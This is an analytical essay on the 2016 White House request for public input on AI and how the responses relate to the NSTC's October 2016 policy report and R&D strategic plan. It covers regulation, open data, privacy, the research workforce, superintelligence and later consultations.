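Later events have contradicted Colleen and Lopez-Gonzalez on these points. The general-purpose models of 2026 came mainly from machine learning, and they can hold conversations and prove new theorems. In R46, Patrick Winston and Gerald Sussman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a criticism that has held up better, which was that deep learning produced only "a set of numerical weights", with no coherent account of why a system acted as it did. They wanted to bar autonomous systems that could affect people's welfare unless those systems could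 explain their decisions in a form that others could challenge. Today's models can produce fluent explanations, but these may not describe the calculation that led to the decision.

Respondents usually recommended the field they worked in. Colleen's company sold conversational software, and Lopez-Gonzalez asked OSTP to support private companies doing research like hers. The responses are more useful for finding gaps in research than for deciding how to divide the budget. For instance, Candace Sidner, a robotics researcher at Worcester Polytechnic Institute (R80), pointed out that very few studies had followed people and robots working together for weeks or months.

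### Open data and privacy

Machine-learning systems need examples to learn from, and several respondents thought the government could supply them:

| Respondent | Data requested | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nicholson, Skymind (R1) | High-quality public data sets | ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had led to major advances in computer vision |
| Engel, West Desert Enterprises (R35) | Health records with personal details removed but errors left in | Medical systems have to cope with imperfect records |
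| Dennis Cooper, private individual (R72) | Shared sets maintained by a third party | Developers could test and score systems that affect safety |
| Nick Brestoff, Intraspexion (R88) | Companies' internal documents about dangerous products, with names removed | Software could warn other companies before anyone was hurt |
| Beltran, Boeing (R94) | Transport data, including flight recordings of disasters that pilots averted | Autonomous systems could learn how to recover |

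Daniel Bryant, a software engineer (R4), wanted a replacement for the PDF format. Programs often have to convert the image of a PDF page back into text, which introduces mistakes. A format designed for machines would make new documents usable without anyone collecting a special data set.

Cooper wanted the same collections used for both training and acceptance tests. Because a system can do well on examples it has already seen and fail on new ones, the organisation in charge would also have to keep some examples secret.

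Privacy was a harder problem. Oezer wanted the government to update health-privacy rules so systems could learn from identifiable records and follow patients over time. OpenAI warned that attackers might recover confidential patient information from a finished diagnostic system. It recommended research on differential privacy, a technique that adds carefully measured random noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the result. The noise can make a system less accurate, particularly for rare diseases with few patients to learn from.

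### Keeping university staff

Colleen warned that technology companies were luring away so many professors that computer science departments "risk collapse". Olney also blamed a lack of opportunities within universities. Neither gave figures. The Federal Register notice had asked about keeping faculty, but that part is missing from the versions of the training question that GoodAI and CloudMinds copied into their responses. As with data sets, some people may never have seen the question about faculty.

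OpenAI, addressing the shortage as an employer, wrote that most of the world's top machine-learning researchers were not US citizens and asked for easier immigration for skilled workers. This change would increase the supply of potential professors. But companies could hire the newcomers too, so universities would still need to offer better pay, more computing power or more freedom to choose research topics.

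## Regulation, and what the October 2016 reports took from the responses

On 12 October 2016, the Obama administration issued its policy report on AI (the October report) and the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (the R&D plan) by the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC). The October report makes 23 recommendations, none of which calls for a new law or agency covering AI as a whole. The NSTC wrote that respondents to the request for information (RFI) took the same view.

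### The "general consensus" on regulation

According to the NSTC, the responses showed a "general consensus" against broad rules for developing or using AI, at least for the time being. The NSTC also made the stronger claim that commenters considered the goals and structure of existing regulations sufficient and wanted agencies to adapt them where necessary. For example, some commenters thought vehicle-safety regulators could handle driverless cars within the current system.

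The NSTC gave no figures for either claim. Its footnote cites only a post that Felten and Lyons wrote on Medium when they released the compilation. They did not mention regulation in their announcement on the White House website the same day.

Several of the longer responses support the first claim. MIRI (R136) and the Future of Humanity Institute (R97) opposed broad regulation at that stage. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center (R111) wanted the government to educate consumers and work with developers without "endangering ongoing developments". Manuel Beltran of Boeing (R94) wrote that nobody should impede the benefits of narrow AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, R105) argued that "false perceptions of threat" should not be a reason to curtail research.

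The early entries in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's compilation look very different. At least six of the first 26 propose or endorse rules for AI:

| Respondent | Proposal | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Nicholson, Skymind (R1) | Transparency about how algorithms work | Software for courts and police |
| Parham Sepehri (R14) | A law placing AI in the public domain | All AI technology |
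| Travis McCrory, student (R16) | Existing safety rules, with developers responsible for harm | All AI, case by case |
| Victor Duckarmenn (R20) | A regulated public utility that poor families could afford, and a ban on spying on citizens | Most uses of AI |
| Stefano Albrecht, University of Texas (R24) | Clear laws on who is accountable for mistakes | Software acting on someone's behalf |
| William Branch (R26) | Independent testing and a way for people to switch the system off | All autonomous software |

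Nicholson's and Albrecht's proposals are compatible with the NSTC's first claim. Someone can oppose a licensing system for all AI research and still want courts to explain how they use risk-scoring software. AAAI's response took both kinds of position, since it also asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. The proposals from Sepehri, Duckarmenn and Branch are harder to reconcile with the consensus because their rules would apply to most or all AI. Among these 26 respondents, Daniel Weiss (R19) came closest to opposing regulation, writing that he wanted AI to transform society "unfettered".

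However, these entries do not represent the whole compilation well, because private individuals wrote most of them and many institutions sent their papers near the deadline. The total also depends on what counts as a view on regulation. For example, Quianah Strawberrie (R18) wanted legal rights for artificial minds, which is a demand for new law but not for limits on AI developers.

A count would still need to show how many people discussed regulation at all. Suppose that 40 of the 161 entries discussed it and 30 of those opposed broad rules. Opponents would make up 75% of the entries that discussed regulation but only 19% of all entries. Either figure could be accurate, but "the general consensus of the RFI commenters" suggests agreement across the whole group.

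The responses give less support to the claim that commenters found existing regulation sufficient. McCrory thought it was, but Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville (R22) called the legal system "hopelessly behind our technological abilities". Tim Dibble (R27) asked whether the law needed a different standard for driverless cars. Courts judge a driver's actions by what a reasonable person would have done with the same information, but a driverless car has more sensors and faster reactions than any person. Patrick Winston and Gerald Sussman (R46) wanted to bar some autonomous systems that could not explain their decisions, which would also have required a new rule.

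The NSTC used the word "consensus" loosely elsewhere too. Its October report said the consensus among private-sector experts was that general AI was at least decades away, but a footnote gives expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away. In the R&D plan, issued the same day, the NSTC wrote that there was "no general consensus", although most researchers expected general AI to take decades.

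### The approach to regulation in the October report

The NSTC wanted regulators to begin with a product's risks, including any that AI might reduce. If existing rules covered a risk, officials should ask whether those rules needed to change. Where new requirements would raise costs or delay useful products, officials should look for cheaper ones that protected safety and fair competition equally well. The NSTC also recommended that agencies include technical experts in senior-level discussions of regulation.

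Its main examples were drones and driverless cars. A federal rule that took effect on 29 August 2016 allowed widespread commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds. The drones had to fly below 400 feet, in daylight and within sight of a licensed operator, and could not fly over people. Regulators planned to relax these limits as evidence of safe operation accumulated. For cars, the Department of Transportation had issued a policy in September with a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and a model policy for states.

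The drone rule was in force before OSTP released the responses, so agencies were already adapting existing regulation to new technology. The RFI gave the administration support for this approach.

### Diversity and autonomous weapons

Apart from describing how the consultation ran, the NSTC mentioned the responses in only two places in the October report. In the first, it wrote that "many" of them discussed diversity in the AI workforce. These commenters thought that people from varied backgrounds should help build AI, partly because a narrow group of developers might overlook biases in their algorithms. The NSTC itself added that women made up 18% of computer science graduates, down from 37% in 1984, and 13.7% of participants at a leading AI conference in 2015.

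The NSTC cited no responses for this claim. None of the first 26 entries discusses the gender or race of people working in AI. Mark Finlayson (R21) wanted social scientists involved in AI research for their expertise. Henry Claypool's point about people with disabilities (R60) concerned who took part in the debate, not who worked in the field.

Still, 20 of the later responses would be enough to justify "many". OSTP's list of topics did not mention diversity, so respondents who discussed it raised it themselves. The NSTC recommended a study of how to increase the size, quality and diversity of the AI workforce. The workshops, which had covered the subject extensively, were a second source for that recommendation.

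The other mention is a footnote on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's direct control. It cites the comments from DeepMind and Human Rights Watch as examples of experts raising the issue. The NSTC identified individual responses nowhere else, and it did not describe what either organisation had proposed. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, but the NSTC recommended only that the government finish a single policy consistent with international humanitarian law. A 2012 Pentagon directive already required senior officials to review such weapons before development and again before use, but did not prohibit them.

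### The research plan

The R&D plan mentions the RFI once, in a list of sources. The other sources were federal agencies, public discussions at AI meetings, a survey of agencies that invested in computing research, and published work on AI. The NSTC did not explain how much weight it gave each source.

The plan sets out seven strategies:

1. Invest in long-term AI research.
2. Develop better ways for people and AI systems to work together.
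3. Study the ethical, legal and social implications of AI.
4. Make AI systems safe and secure.
5. Develop shared public data sets and test environments.
6. Create standards and benchmarks for measuring AI.
7. Find out what research workforce the country needs.

When the NSTC's AI subcommittee commissioned the plan on 15 June, 12 days before the RFI appeared, it asked for a focus on research that industry was unlikely to fund and for attention to the need for more AI researchers. Many respondents also asked for long-term research and more AI specialists. Their responses cannot have been the source of the plan's two priorities, but they may have affected the details.

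The fourth strategy includes a short passage on long-term safety that goes well beyond the near-term problems in the October report. It covers systems that might eventually rewrite their own software, and calls for research on four safeguards: monitoring whether such a system still follows its designers' original goals, confining it during evaluation, inferring what its users value (value learning), and designing values that it provably cannot change. Nick Bostrom had recommended value learning in R97. The NSTC did not attribute any of the four safeguards to the RFI.

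### Why similar ideas do not prove influence

The October documents share many ideas with the responses, but the NSTC usually credited another source or none:

| Idea | Some respondents who raised it | How the NSTC treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding broad regulation | MIRI (R136), Niskanen Center (R111) | Credited the RFI |
| Concern about autonomous weapons | DeepMind (R98), Human Rights Watch | Credited the RFI |
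| A field of AI safety engineering | AAAI (R105) | Credited a workshop |
| The problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Google (R145), X (R104) | Credited workshop speakers |
| More public money for research | Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (R64) | Credited "workshops and public outreach" |
| Open data for training AI | Nicholson (R1), Daniel Bryant (R4) | Recommended it without crediting anyone |
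| Limits on decision speed and scale | AAAI (R105) | Did not recommend it |
| At least 5% of AI funding for safety and related work | Richard Mallah (R95) | Did not recommend it |
| AI in the public domain | Sepehri (R14) | Did not recommend it |

The phrase "public outreach" could include the RFI, so the responses may have contributed to the case for research funding. The NSTC said that business leaders, technologists and economists had asked for more money. It also made its own economic argument that companies underinvest in basic research because other firms benefit from the results without paying for them.

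Respondents often had more than one way to reach officials. AAAI and the Computing Community Consortium, whose response Wright announced in September, had co-hosted the Washington workshop. Officials could have learned about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* without Google's response, because its first author spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop.

The reports also cited other respondents' publications. The NSTC's R&D plan cited two of Yampolskiy's papers, both published before he answered the RFI. Its October report cited Bostrom's survey of AI experts and a paper on adversarial examples by OpenAI's Ian Goodfellow. Officials therefore knew these respondents' work, but they may not have learned of it from the responses.

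Sometimes officials and respondents used the same source. Nicholson linked to a May 2016 ProPublica investigation of racial bias in software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Workshop speakers often cited the investigation too, and the NSTC discussed it in the October report. The report then recommended that federal agencies review their grants to states and cities to ensure that any AI systems bought with the money, for use in important decisions about individuals, were sufficiently transparent. Nicholson had wanted transparency for every such algorithm in the justice system, regardless of who paid for it.

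The R&D plan's strategies cover so much of AI that almost any request for research would match one of them, which makes coincidental matches even more likely. Stronger evidence of influence would be an unusual proposal that appeared first in a response and then in a later draft, or an official's notes linking the two. The ideas the NSTC left out are slightly more informative, because most would have required it to restrict AI companies or commit a fixed share of funding.

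### Superintelligence and current policy

The NSTC's Committee on Technology concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned as follows:

1. The long-term fears might or might not be justified.
2. In either case, the best near-term policies would be almost exactly the same.
3. Those policies were to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
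4. The government should therefore give superintelligence some attention but not let it drive policy.

The second step is the most questionable. Work on present problems prepares the government for later ones only if the two are similar, and Andrew Critch of MIRI had argued in R84 that some dangers would not appear in near-term systems. The committee partly allowed for this by supporting long-term research, but the right amount of that research depends on how serious the risk is. Mallah's 5% of the government's unclassified AI research spending would have been about $55 million in 2015. That might be far too little if the fears were justified and hard to defend if they were not. The committee could call the policies nearly identical because it did not propose an amount.

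MIRI nevertheless called the October report "very promising". It highlighted the report's support for long-term research and its discussion of how to monitor progress towards general AI, and noted that the NSTC had cited a MIRI paper. MIRI also quoted President Obama, who had told *Wired* that there was "some prudence" in looking for signs of general intelligence. Obama expected people to see it coming over several decades. The NSTC recommended that its AI subcommittee track milestones and report on them regularly to senior officials.

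MIRI had reason to be pleased that a White House body had taken its subject seriously and supported research in its field. In the passage MIRI welcomed, that body also told policymakers not to make superintelligence a priority. The two positions are consistent if research was the immediate need, and MIRI had asked for research.

Bill Hibbard, who wrote a 2002 book on superintelligent machines, was more critical. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016), he objected to a passage noting that many people compared AI's promise to the effects of mobile computing. He thought a better comparison was the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He argued that AI would eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people, and that wealthy people would buy greater intelligence and use it to become wealthier. Others would then be unable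 to follow the most important policy debates.

Hibbard concluded that the recommendations on transparency were too weak, and that the public had a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems. He accepted that publishing the workings might help people build dangerous AI, so he proposed that governments search for powerful AI systems as they do for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Such searches would help only if officials could find a dangerous system before someone used it, and software is much easier to copy and hide than a nuclear weapons plant.

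He blamed the weak recommendations on officials underestimating AI, but he also suspected that they knew the comparison was too modest and had used it to avoid alarming people, in which case ignorance was not the cause. His best argument for transparency, which does not depend on superintelligence, was the Volkswagen case. The company had hidden software in its cars to cheat emissions tests, which showed that an established company could use trade secrecy to conceal wrongdoing.

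### Jobs and the December report

The NSTC's October report left most of the argument about jobs for later. It accepted that AI could eliminate some low- and medium-skill jobs or reduce their pay, and that the government would probably need to act to share the benefits widely. It also cited a study attributing just over a tenth of economic growth in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 to robots. It referred the policy questions to a separate White House working group and recommended a further report by the end of the year.

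The R&D plan also set the subject aside, referring readers to a speech that Jason Furman, chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, had given at the New York workshop in July. Furman worried most that the country did not have enough AI, because productivity was growing too slowly, whereas many respondents, including OpenAI, feared that it would have too much.

The follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, appeared on 20 December 2016. It recommended investment in AI, better education and training, and help for workers who lost their jobs. Several respondents had proposed the same remedies, but the overlap is again weak evidence that the responses influenced the report. Retraining was already a standard way to address automation, and White House economists had been working on the subject before the RFI closed.

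### Later consultations

The government asked for comments on the R&D plan itself in September 2018. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, accepted responses until 26 October and published them. Amazon Web Services complained that the plan described broad areas of interest without setting national priorities for specific problems, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Wants More Detail on AI R&D Plan*. The criticism was fair, since the NSTC had stated in 2016 that the order of the strategies did not indicate their importance and that the plan did not set research agendas for individual agencies.

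The revised plan of June 2019 kept most of the original and added an eighth strategy, on partnerships between the government and the private sector. *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, describes the update as taking the responses into consideration. The effect of this consultation is easier to investigate than that of the 2016 one because people were commenting on an existing plan, which can be compared with the revision. Even so, the new strategy could have come from the agencies or from companies' other contacts with officials.

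In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000, over 60 times as many as OSTP received in 2016. At five minutes per response, one person could read the 2016 responses in less than two working days but would need more than 800 hours to read those from 2025. Officials who want to report a consensus from that many comments have to sample them or sort them with software, and readers can check the result only if the officials publish their method.
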